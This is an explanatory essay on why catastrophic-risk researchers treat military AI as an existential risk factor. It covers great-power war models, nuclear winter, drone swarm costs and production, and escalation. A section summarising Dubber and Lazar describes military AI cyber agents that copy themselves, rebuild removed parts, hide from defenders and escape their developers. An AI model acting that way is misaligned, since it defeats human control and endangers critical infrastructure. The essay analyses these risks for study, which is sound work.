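# Why catastrophic-risk researchers count military AI among existential risk factors

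## What an existential risk factor is, and why war between great powers counts as one

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from software that schedules supply convoys to weapons that select their own targets. People who study threats to humanity's survival worry that it makes other disasters more likely, above all a nuclear war or a failure to keep very capable AI systems under human control. They therefore call it an existential risk factor. Most of them do not expect autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, to end civilisation. Human-rights and humanitarian organisations also campaign against autonomous weapons, but their concern starts with the individual people these weapons kill.

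Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, date the academic study of existential risk to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell had warned in the 1950s that nuclear weapons could extinguish the human species. The field's work on AI has mostly concerned systems that match or surpass people at nearly everything. In 2023, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke wrote in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that existing research, with a few exceptions, had paid relatively little attention to how military uses of AI might lead to catastrophe.

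### Existential and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or the permanent destruction of most of its long-term potential, wording that follows the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Bostrom's older definition also included both. Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. Humanity could survive and still lose most of its potential. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a dictatorship with good enough technology might control the whole world for ever.

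An existential catastrophe must be permanent, which is hard to judge at the time. Greaves points out that someone living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not know whether it would last, so if the definition depends on how things actually turn out, nobody could be sure at the time that an existential catastrophe had happened. She still finds such a definition reasonable. She turns to definitions based on expected value, meaning how much of the future's value one should expect to lose, because she worries that the first kind includes too much. Helping someone across the road might, through a chain of unforeseeable accidents, bring about a permanent tyranny a century later, and would then seem to count as an existential catastrophe itself. The permanence requirement also makes it unclear whether a war would count. A war that killed a billion people would be the worst event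 in history but might not qualify, because the survivors might rebuild.

Disasters of that sort belong to a lower category, the global catastrophe, which has no agreed threshold. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in an early and influential treatment, thought that 10,000 deaths might be too few and that 10 million deaths, or ten trillion dollars of economic loss, would be enough. Maas and colleagues set the threshold between the two, at one million deaths within anything from minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They need a number because weapons produce borderline cases. An attack with a new weapon might plausibly kill some hundreds of thousands of people and then stop, whereas an asteroid large enough to matter would exceed any threshold. The Second World War, which killed about 66 million people, was a global catastrophe by all these definitions but not an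 existential one, and it barely shows in a graph of world population.

Researchers who insist on the difference usually do so because of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority. Ord calls safeguarding humanity's future "the defining challenge of our time". If the people still to come could vastly outnumber those alive now, then losing all of them is far worse than any disaster from which humanity recovers, and even a tiny cut in the probability of that loss has great expected value.

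Greaves says that the premises are contestable. The conclusion follows easily if the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. It is much less clear on views that count only benefits and harms to particular people, or that give relieving suffering a strong priority over creating happiness. Some writers even hold that humans harm animals so much that an early extinction would be a net gain. A reader who rejects longtermism can still care about risk factors, because a great-power war would kill many living people long before it threatened humanity's long-term potential.

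### The test

A risk factor is anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* pairs it with the security factor, which lowers that probability. Ord took the idea from public health. Researchers who measure the global burden of disease sort illness by causes such as cancer and heart attacks, but they also estimate how much of all illness would disappear if nobody smoked, since smoking contributes to many diseases without being one itself.

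Ord describes the equivalent test in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview from 2020 with a nonprofit that gives career advice. Imagine a button that guarantees there will be no war between great powers for the next hundred years and changes nothing else directly. How much lower would the total existential risk be? Written out, with X for an existential catastrophe within the period and F for the factor:

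contribution of F = P(X) − P(X if F were removed)

Ord puts the total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, and guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove something like a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage points.

Risks and risk factors can be compared because they now share a unit. Humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries, so Ord infers that all natural risks together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, come to less than one in 2,000 per century. By Ord's figures, great-power war contributes more than thirty times as much existential risk as all natural risks combined. The comparison was partly a criticism of Ord's own circle, where people would admire someone working on asteroids but not think of someone working on relations between the United States and China as a colleague.

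The button would remove the fear of war as well as the fighting. Ord arrives at a tenth because he thinks governments living without that threat would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

### Clare's model

Great-power war is direct armed conflict between states with global interests and the strength to defend them, such as the United States, China and Russia. *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* (Tse, 2018) discusses how such a war raises the risk of catastrophe. In 2022 Stephen Clare, a researcher on the subject, tried to break Ord's single guess into parts and distinguished three pathways.

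International tension can do damage even without war. Rivals cooperate less on shared dangers and rush to develop technologies they would otherwise treat with care. The Cold War is the standard example. The two superpowers never fought each other directly, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons for decades after signing the treaty that bans them. A war itself might bring nuclear weapons into use, or weapons that do not yet exist. Afterwards, a weakened civilisation might succumb to the next disaster, or a victorious regime might make its own values permanent.

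Clare estimated that, by 2100, there is about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers, about a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 1 to 2% chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war. Clare noted that the last figure is close to Ord's, but this doesn't confirm either estimate. Both are informed guesses by people in the same small field, and Ord's figure also covers the effects of tension without war, which Clare left out.

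More than 99% of the risk in Clare's model comes from future weapons. Even if a war occurs, Clare put the chance of permanent domination by a victor at about one in 10,000, and gave the same odds to a second disaster that kills the survivors. Clare thought states were more likely than not to develop transformative new weapons, and put the chance of their use in a great-power war at 30 to 70% and the chance that such use would end in existential catastrophe at 0.5 to 25%. With a 35% chance of war and a 50% chance that the weapons are developed, the low ends of these ranges multiply to about 0.03% and the high ends to about 3%. Almost all of that hundredfold spread comes from the last estimate, which is a guess about weapons that don't exist yet.

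Several of the academics whom Clare consulted disliked the whole exercise. They objected that the model has no feedback loops, although new weapons change how tense relations between states are, and that it leaves out smaller states, which can build terrible weapons or draw large states into conflict. Clare conceded that tension might sometimes help, for instance by speeding up defensive technology.

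### How weakly the numbers are grounded

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a later profile by Clare, starts from the historical rate of roughly two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years. If that means a constant 2% chance each year, the chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years is about 80%. The same assumption gives a 20% chance of no such war in the eight decades since 1945, so the long peace could be luck. It could also result from nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy or international institutions. Clare gives weight to both explanations and estimates about a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050.

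The record is much less helpful for the worst wars. Most wars are small and a few are enormous. In the standard data set, which begins in 1816, the median war killed 8,000 combatants and the average war 334,000. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical curve to these data and extended it to estimate the chance that any given war would kill everyone, which he put at one in 3,300 or more. At one in 3,300, fifty wars in a century would carry a 1.5% chance of extinction. Clare thinks this is too high because such a war would have to be over a hundred times larger than the Second World War.

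Other curves give very different answers. Braumoeller's is a power law, in which the probability of a war falls slowly as its death toll rises and never reaches zero, even for death tolls larger than the world's population. *Can a war cause human extinction*, a critique posted on the effective altruism movement's forum, fits about a hundred kinds of curve to the deadliest tenth of years and reports a preferred extinction risk of about 6 in 100 trillion per year, about a billionth of the figure implied by Clare's work. But 102 of the curves fitted the data about equally well, and they gave extinction risks from zero to 15.7% a year. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for twenty years, commented that such calculations "are fun, but they are not science".

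Clauset's verdict seems right, but it doesn't make the tiny number more trustworthy than the large one, because the record contains no war in which two states fired nuclear weapons at each other. The 80,000 Hours profile estimates a 0.05 to 2% chance that a war this century will seriously damage the long-term future, but says of the question as a whole that "we really don't know". Even without a reliable number, great-power war is probably a larger source of existential risk than asteroids, and quite possibly a much larger one.

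### Whether nuclear war could end civilisation

Researchers agree that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite the American war plan of 1962, which would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. Researchers disagree about what would follow such a war.

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and others proposed the theory of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight, cools the ground and ruins harvests around the world. The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues later argued that 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas would be enough to cripple world agriculture. One estimate is that a limited war of this kind would cut American and Chinese maize and wheat production by 20 to 40% for five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation.

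Each step can fail to occur or turn out milder than the models predict. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report that the US Congress ordered, places the largest uncertainties at the start of the chain, in how much would burn and how much smoke it would make, and at the end, in how ecosystems and societies would respond. Errors at the start carry through every later step. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, describes scientists as divided. Much would also depend on whether people could switch to other sources of food, which *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* treats as crucial in the longer term.

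Even a severe nuclear winter might fall short of an existential catastrophe. According to some analyses that Maas and colleagues review, humanity would probably survive the death of more than 90%, or even more than 99.99%, of the world's people. Others reply that the survivors might slowly die out or rebuild a much worse society. Ord, who takes the danger seriously, says in *The Precipice Revisited* that there is no known scientific pathway from all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, but adds that the arsenals will probably grow. Ord estimated the direct existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century, while 80,000 Hours puts it at about 0.01%.

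If nuclear war carries a 0.1% existential risk and great-power war adds 1.7 percentage points in all, then nuclear weapons can account for at most about 6% of what great-power war adds. The rest must come through other risks, and the two big ones on Ord's list are engineered pandemics, at one in thirty, and AI that does not share human aims, at one in ten. Accidental nuclear war is the best-documented route from military AI to existential catastrophe, but on these estimates it is a minor one.

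### Three difficulties with the concept

The same event can be both a risk and a risk factor. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone directly, or it could cause a famine or war that does. Nuclear war is a direct risk, though a disputed one, and it would also leave the survivors less able to handle later threats. This overlap is acceptable as long as researchers do not count the same deaths twice.

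Adding the contributions of different risk factors together is a more serious mistake. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that requires both a great-power war and a badly built automated weapon. Eliminating either one would remove the whole 2%, so each factor contributes 2 percentage points, but together they also contribute 2, not 4. Ord says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the contributions of different factors overlap, so once one factor has been eliminated, eliminating the next will reduce risk by less than its own figure suggests. Any figure for military AI will therefore overlap with the figure for great-power war, and the two can't be added.

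The idea is also very broad. Better schooling would probably make humanity a little safer, so bad schooling is a risk factor, and so is almost anything else that makes societies work badly. Ord called the observation "dangerous" because people could relabel whatever they already wanted to do as work on existential risk and lose sight of the few neglected problems that matter most. The remedy is to show that a factor adds a lot of risk, and the amount it adds is proportional to the risks it acts on. In a second example from Ord, suppose there is a one in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would multiply the risk of extinction by natural pandemic by ten. Ord puts the pandemic risk at about one in 10,000, so this plausible link would add less than one in 20,000, a trivial amount. If climate stress instead raised the one in ten risk from AI by a tenth, it would add one percentage point.

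### Where military AI enters

Different uses of military AI do harm in different ways, so judging how large a risk factor it is requires considering them separately. Much military AI is routine. During the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the US military planned its logistics with an AI tool so useful that the Pentagon's research agency claimed it had repaid thirty years of spending on AI. Such software affects existential risk only indirectly. Most of the argument concerns four other uses.

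Weapons have had some autonomy since at least the Second World War, when navies used torpedoes that steered by sound. A 2017 survey counted 49 deployed systems that could select and engage targets without an operator. Drone swarms might kill on a very large scale, but the more common worry is that autonomous weapons change when states decide to fight and how quickly the fighting escalates.

*Decision-support systems* analyse data and propose targets or actions to a human who formally decides. The danger comes from automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and from the pace of the proposals.

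*Early warning and nuclear command and control* covers the sensors, communications, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack and to order, carry out or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. An error here could do more harm than an error anywhere else, even if no machine ever has authority to launch.

*Cyber operations* use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in an opponent's computers, or to defend one's own. Victims often cannot tell quickly who attacked them or why. Maas and colleagues describe how an intrusion into a network used by conventional forces could look like an attack on nuclear command if nuclear command uses the same network. They also describe how a third party could use such confusion to set two nuclear powers against each other.

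For any use of military AI to count as an existential risk factor, it must make great-power war more likely or more destructive, or weaken human control over AI in general, and that effect must raise the probability of an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen outline the route through weakened control. In their account, rivalry over AI discourages safety precautions, makes international agreements harder to reach and draws money into deliberately harmful systems, and none of this requires AI more capable than that of 2022. They set aside the benefits of AI, so they show that harmful routes exist but leave open the net effect, which determines whether something is a risk factor. If better sensors prevent more false alarms than bad software causes, military AI in that use lowers the risk and is a security factor.

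As a rough illustration, suppose military AI raised the chance of a great-power war this century from 30% to 35%, an invented figure. If all of Ord's 1.7 points of risk came from wars that actually break out, each war would carry nearly a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, and the extra five points of war would add about a quarter of a percentage point to existential risk. With the bottom of the 80,000 Hours range, they would add less than a hundredth of a point. On the other branch, if military competition increased Ord's one in ten risk from AI by a tenth, it would add a whole point even without a war. The branch through war has more historical evidence, including close calls and some limited statistics, while the branch through control of AI could matter more but has much less evidence.

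## Whether autonomous weapons could kill millions by themselves

Both of these paths to catastrophe are indirect. Autonomous weapons would be a direct cause of global catastrophe if they could kill a million people without setting off some other disaster. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, argues that one kind of autonomous weapon could. Others who have done the calculations mostly doubt it, which is why researchers call military AI a risk factor.

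### Aguirre's argument

Aguirre worries mainly about small, cheap drones that hunt people, and less about autonomous weapons that attack tanks or ships. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person's decision kill many people directly, with very little support. Rifles, tanks and aircraft do not qualify, because an army needs roughly ten times as many soldiers to kill ten times as many people with them. Drones that find and attack people without a pilot would not need more soldiers as their numbers grew, so one person could release a hundred thousand as easily as a hundred.

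The Future of Life Institute dramatised the idea in its *Slaughterbots* films of 2017 and 2021. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* describes the first film, in which a drone of about 100 grams recognises a particular person, attaches itself to his head and explodes. Terrorists later send a group of drones to attack a university campus. The security analyst Paul Scharre replied that people should not fear slaughterbots. Aguirre and three colleagues answered that states have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence is hard and that terrorists could obtain the drones. At about the same time, 31 homemade drones, each costing an estimated $200, attacked a Russian base in Syria and did millions of dollars' worth of damage.

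Aguirre thinks that mass production could bring the price of a lethal drone down to $100. He supposes that half of the drones fail and that delivery doubles the cost:

cost per death = ($100 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = $400

An attack that killed 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. On the same assumptions, a million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million.

Maas and colleagues compare this with published cost estimates for nuclear weapons. The table converts their figures to a cost per death, assuming that each warhead kills 100,000 people, fewer than died at Hiroshima.

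| Weapon | Estimated cost | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 small drones | $40 million | $400 |
| American B61 bomb | $4.9 million | $49 |
| B61 bomb with a twentieth of the B-52H bomber that carries it | $7 million | $70 |
| Minuteman III missile with three warheads | $48.5 million | $162 |
| North Korean warhead | $18–53 million | $180–530 |

Drones cost more per death than American nuclear weapons and about as much as North Korean ones. Maas and colleagues judge swarms somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. But these prices exclude the billions a country spends developing its first bomb, and a bomb also needs fissile material, which governments control closely. Drones need neither, so the comparison matters most for a state or group that cannot get nuclear weapons. Such a group might find biological weapons cheaper still. A 1969 UN study,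 now badly dated, put the cost of inflicting the same civilian casualties over the same area at $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological ones.

Aguirre also expects people to use drones more readily than nuclear weapons. An attacker could use drones to target only soldiers, or one ethnic group, and the buildings and farmland would still be fit to occupy afterwards. A weapon that kills fewer people per attack could therefore kill more in total if leaders were more willing to use it.

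### Why others doubt it

Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms are unlikely to kill a million people in the near future. Besides doubting that swarms would save money, they point to limits on production. In 2019 the defence information company Janes estimated that buyers worldwide would acquire about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. The civilian market was larger, at about five million consumer drones in 2020 and a forecast 9.6 million by 2030. Maas and colleagues accept that attacks on a catastrophic scale could become possible if the whole civilian industry switched to making weapons, but they take the small size of the military market as evidence that this is far off.

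Drone size is another obstacle to killing on this scale. A manufacturer might make insect-sized drones by the million, but they would have too little power, range, computing capacity and payload to do much more than reconnaissance. Drones that can kill at a useful distance are bigger and harder to make in such numbers. Fewer would be needed if each carried enough explosive to kill dozens of people, but the supply of explosives would then limit the attack. The attacker would also have to bring all the drones within reach of their victims.

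Finally, most governments that could kill millions with autonomous weapons already have deadlier weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, thinks a swarm could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but less than most other nuclear weapons. Terrorists have no such weapons, but Maas and colleagues think they would struggle to prepare an attack of this size without anyone noticing.

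Alexey Turchin asks whether drones could kill everyone, or almost everyone, and names four conditions under which they might:

- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, arrives late compared with progress in manufacturing and in narrower AI.
- Drones become extremely cheap, at less than $1 each.
- Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
- The world's armed forces come to treat swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians.

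Turchin estimates a roughly 1% chance that drones alone would cause human extinction, but does not derive the number. He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war. The extinction scenario also depends on advanced AI arriving late, which fast progress in general-purpose AI has since made less likely.

The price condition depends on how many people the weapon is meant to kill. Turchin assumes that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon and that there are ten billion people to kill, which allows $10 per drone if every drone succeeds. Maas and colleagues repeat the $1 threshold when they discuss how swarms might reach a million deaths, but that would take far fewer drones. If half the drones succeeded, $100 billion would pay for the necessary two million at $50,000 each, so money is not the obstacle to an attack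 on that scale.

### Drone production in 2025 and 2026

Production is no longer an obstacle either. The war in Ukraine has created an industry that was not in the forecasts of 2019 and 2020. Its main product is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera, usually into a target.

In July 2024 Russia's defence minister claimed an output of nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day, Janes reported. Two years later First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said Russian companies could supply over 15,000 a day, a number that had taken a month in 2023, according to the state news agency TASS. That daily rate comes to about 5.5 million a year. Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says Russia plans even more, 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, The Moscow Times (2026) reported.

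Ukraine claims to make more. President Zelensky gives a figure of 10 million drones of all kinds a year and a target of 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). In November the news agency РБК-Україна relayed an outside estimate of eight to nine million FPV drones alone this year, in *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. The defence ministry's purchasing agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones by October as in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026).

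The available figures for China cover civilian drones. Chinese customs recorded exports of more than 2.4 million in the first half of 2026, about 25% more than a year earlier, and Chinese companies hold over 80% of the world's civil and commercial market, according to 蕃新聞's *大陸無人機稱霸全球市場 上半年出口逾240萬架、年增25%* (2026). China may make far fewer military drones, but with this much manufacturing capacity it could presumably make a great many armed ones if its government chose to.

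The Russian and Ukrainian numbers come from governments at war, which have reasons to inflate them. But even if each government reported three times its true FPV output, the two countries together would make more than four million a year, over twice as many as Aguirre calculates it would take to kill a million people. Russia now claims to make more FPV drones in a day than the total number of attack drones Janes expected the whole world to buy in a decade. Janes was probably counting larger, reusable aircraft, so its forecast may have been reasonable for those but missed FPV drones, which mattered more.

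### What still limits a swarm

Even with millions of drones, the number of people an army can kill still depends on how many soldiers it has. Most FPV drones need a pilot, and pilots need other people to supply and protect them and to repair the drones. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026) that Russia's drone units had grown from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by May. Manturov's production figure works out to only about four new FPV drones a month for each of them.

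Software that replaced the pilot would change this, and several countries are working on it. Powers reports that Britain has signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms. Maas and colleagues describe the Israeli military's use of swarms to locate, identify and strike targets in Gaza in 2021, and a UN report suggesting that Turkish-made drones had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control. These deployments were small, but the need for pilots is the constraint most likely to disappear, because removing it takes better software rather than a new industry.

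The war also gives some idea of how often drones kill. If half of the FPV drones that Ukraine makes in a year each killed someone, they would kill more than four million people, far more than have died in the whole war. Aguirre's success rate is therefore much too high for attacks on an army. Soldiers disperse, take shelter and jam radio signals, and many drones attack vehicles or are still in storage. Unprepared civilians in a city would be much easier to kill, so the rate for them would be higher than in the war. If one drone in a hundred killed someone, killing a million people would take 100 million drones and, at Aguirre's prices, $20 billion. A great power could afford that, but 100 million drones is ten years of Ukraine's claimed output.

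Range is a harder limit. Turchin estimated that a cheap battery-powered drone flies for about ten minutes and covers one or two kilometres. Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres are far less numerous. Ukraine makes about 300 a day, or roughly 110,000 a year, and wants to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Vivdych (2026) reports in *Russia's secret drone math* that leaked documents describe a factory that could supply Russia with carbon fibre for 28,000 more long-range drones a year by 2029. That would be a 78% increase, which implies that Russia now makes about 36,000 a year. To kill a million people with a year of Ukraine's current output, each drone would have to kill about nine, even if defenders shot none down.

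Large drones could carry small ones and release them near the target, as Aguirre and his colleagues predicted in their reply to Scharre. Weight would not rule out killing a million people this way, since two million drones of 100 grams each, or two for each death, would weigh only 200 tonnes. Aguirre thinks that enough drones to kill 100,000 people might fit in a shipping container. But a global catastrophe, as Maas and colleagues define it, involves several regions of the world, so the attacker would have to place fleets near cities in many countries before any of those countries' governments found a fleet.

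Defenders shoot down most long-range drones. President Zelensky says Ukraine intercepts more than 90% of propeller-driven Shaheds, attack drones that Russia adapted from an Iranian design, but only about 55% of the newer jet-powered ones (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). The share that gets through is therefore about four and a half times as high for the jet-powered drones. Russia claims it shot down over 39,000 Ukrainian long-range drones in roughly the first half of 2026, but nobody has verified this (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *Russian MoD claims it shot down nearly 40,000 Ukrainian long-range drones*).

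Interception at these rates is expensive. In an interview quoted in Sereda's *Russia is scaling back missile production and focusing on drones*, Zelensky said that stopping 1,000 drones takes 2,000 to 3,000 interceptors at $3,000 to $5,000 each. That is $6,000 to $15,000 per attacking drone. Some Ukrainian interceptors cost less than $2,000, but even those would be too expensive to use against $100 drones. People would have to rely on nets, jamming, guns and staying indoors to protect themselves from very small drones. Turchin points out that jamming is less effective against drones that need no radio link, that repeated attacks can break through nets, and that most people cannot live in a basement for more than a few days.

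Production limits therefore no longer give much reason to doubt that drone swarms could kill millions, but the swarms would still be hard to deliver, and there is no obvious motive for using them this way. A state able to place millions of lethal drones across several regions could usually kill as many people faster with missiles it already owns. Drones appeal more to an attacker who wants to choose the victims and keep the territory, and that attacker may not need to reach several regions.

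### Chemical and biological agents, and genocide

Maas and colleagues leave two possibilities open because so little research exists on them. One is that drones might carry chemical, biological or radiological weapons, as Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek have suggested. The death toll would then depend mostly on the agent. A contagious disease would spread mostly from person to person, so an attacker who had one would hardly need a swarm. Drones would matter more for a substance that does not spread this way, but the attacker would again need enough of them, close enough to enough people. Autonomy would not add much in either case to what an ordinary remote-controlled aircraft could do.

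Genocide and mass repression are more worrying because several of the limits on swarms do not apply when a government attacks people under its own control. The victims have no air defence, the drones need not fly far, and the killing can go on for months. Governments have committed genocide without autonomous weapons, but they needed many people to take part, and some refused, warned the victims or talked afterwards. A fleet that identified its victims by face, clothing or language would need fewer participants, which is the change that concerns Aguirre. A genocide confined to one country would not meet Maas and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe, however many people it killed, and would be unlikely to threaten humanity's long-term potential. This may be why catastrophic-risk researchers have written so little about it.

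### Cyber agents that copy themselves

A drone that escapes control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, compare a single rogue weapon of this kind to an industrial accident. They think software is more dangerous. They use "military cyber agent" to mean an AI system that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human direction. If such an agent could copy itself to computers around the world, seizing a single machine would not stop it. The copies could also store backups of one another's components and rebuild what defenders had removed. Defenders would have to find every piece, and could never be sure that none remained.

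Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states would build such agents and aim them at electricity, water and fuel supplies. A state could coerce others by threatening to cut off these supplies. It could also have an agent retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government, which might appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Competition would push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly. The danger is that an agent spreads beyond its target, or escapes from its developers before it is deployed.

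Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too fragile to work unsupervised. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because network traffic follows published rules and carries its own labels. The WannaCry and NotPetya programs spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage, though neither could adapt. The second objection is that defenders would notice such large programs being copied. Dubber and Lazar point to past thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that went unnoticed for long periods. The third is that a treaty could prevent all this. They doubt it, because cyberweapons are cheap, deniable and hard to inspect, and because stolen American hacking tools spread quickly to criminals after a leak.

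When they wrote, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this sort. They thought AI could already handle almost every stage of an attack separately, but struggled to direct a long operation in a messy, unfamiliar network. That weakness has shrunk a good deal. By late 2026 AI agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they find serious flaws in widely used software. But defenders can use the same agents to find and repair flaws first. Dubber and Lazar recommend AI for defence, but they do not work out whether better agents would help attackers or defenders more.

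It is more doubtful that an agent could copy itself widely, because the most capable models need specialised chips that most computers lack. An agent could split a model across many ordinary machines, but Dubber and Lazar concede that slow and unreliable connections between them would limit its speed and its ability to hide. They think a well-funded state might solve these engineering problems in a few years. Freely downloadable models are only some months behind the best, so a state could start with one of those instead of stealing a model. Still, finishing a day's programming is much easier than keeping hidden copies running for months on other people's machines while the owners try to remove them.

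The death toll is the weakest part of the argument. Dubber and Lazar define a catastrophe as an event that inflicts enormous losses, and place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. The tsunami killed roughly 230,000 people, far fewer than a million. The harm they cite from WannaCry and NotPetya is financial. To kill a million people, a cyber agent would have to keep electricity or water off in several countries for a long time. Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how long it could do so or how many people would die. The number of deaths would depend heavily on whether engineers could run the pumps and power stations by hand, which is one of the precautions they recommend. They make a strong case that a cyber agent would be harder to stop than a drone swarm, but they do not show that it would kill more people.

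## Whether replacing soldiers with machines makes war more likely and harder to stop

Autonomous weapons could be an existential risk factor, even if they never kill a million people directly, by making war between great powers more likely or harder to contain. Researchers give two arguments for this, which people often conflate. One is that leaders will attack more often when fewer of their own soldiers would die. The other is that opposing machines will react to each other faster than people can intervene. The distinction matters because the same improvement can reduce one risk and increase the other. More reliable weapons would cause fewer accidental clashes, but they would also let an army send fewer soldiers, making it politically easier for leaders to attack.

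### The political cost of attacking

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a paper for the leading machine-learning conference ICML, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes leaders more willing to start wars. Machines can already do some of the jobs that soldiers do in battle, and armies plan to hand over many more. An attacker that uses machines loses fewer soldiers. Soldiers' deaths are a large part of what makes a war unpopular at home, so leaders risk less public support by attacking and do it more often. Even if each war kills fewer people, total deaths can rise because there are more wars.

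This problem does not require AI that outperforms people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than soldiers do. They consider this optimistic, but assume it to show that the problem would remain even if the weapons worked well. Better weapons would make it worse, because they can replace more soldiers.

The effect depends on how strong the opponent is. A country that invades a much weaker one with machines faces less opposition at home, and the defenders cannot hurt it by killing its soldiers, so they may turn to terrorism or assassination. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more small clashes between equals, and any of these could grow into a larger war. These clashes matter more for existential risk. Aguirre makes a similar argument and adds that it may be hard to tell who sent an autonomous weapon, so an attacker would have less reason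 to fear retaliation.

Some evidence suggests that leaders are more willing to use force when it puts fewer of their soldiers at risk. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies in which American presidents, national security officials and members of the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But attacking a great power is a much bigger decision than sending a drone to watch a border, because it could lead to the destruction of a country's cities even if few of its soldiers died. Lin-Greenberg also notes studies in which voters cared more about a war's aims and its chance of success than about casualties. Some governments also tolerate casualties better than others. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so saving soldiers might not change its decisions much.

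The argument applies to remotely piloted drones as well as to weapons that choose their own targets, since these drones already keep their pilots out of danger. But as long as most drones need pilots, machines can replace only some of the soldiers in a large war.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that wars between machines would be bloodless. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalls that the inventor of the Gatling gun hoped to save lives by replacing many riflemen with one machine. Later machine guns killed huge numbers of soldiers in the First World War. Scharre expects that people will have to suffer and die before governments agree to end a war. If he is right, leaders who expect to lose only machines will start wars because they have underestimated how much people will suffer and how many will die.

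Scharre sees arguments both ways on whether AI will cause more wars overall. Governments can count an opponent's tanks, but they cannot easily tell whose swarming software is better without fighting, so both sides might expect to win. On the other hand, better surveillance makes a surprise attack harder to prepare. American intelligence saw Russia's invasion of Ukraine coming in 2022 and warned European governments, though the warning did not prevent the invasion.

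### Weapons that react to each other

Commanders want to know in advance what an autonomous weapon will attack, and when. Simple, fixed rules make this easier, but an enemy who works out the rules can exploit them. Aguirre therefore expects armies to build weapons that improvise, which makes them harder for both the enemy and their owners to predict. He also expects armies to compete on reaction time. Two such forces facing each other could act in ways nobody foresaw, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

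However, a weapon's owner could let it approach and dodge unpredictably while strictly limiting what it may attack. Competition might still lead owners to loosen these limits. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, reports that some Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control.

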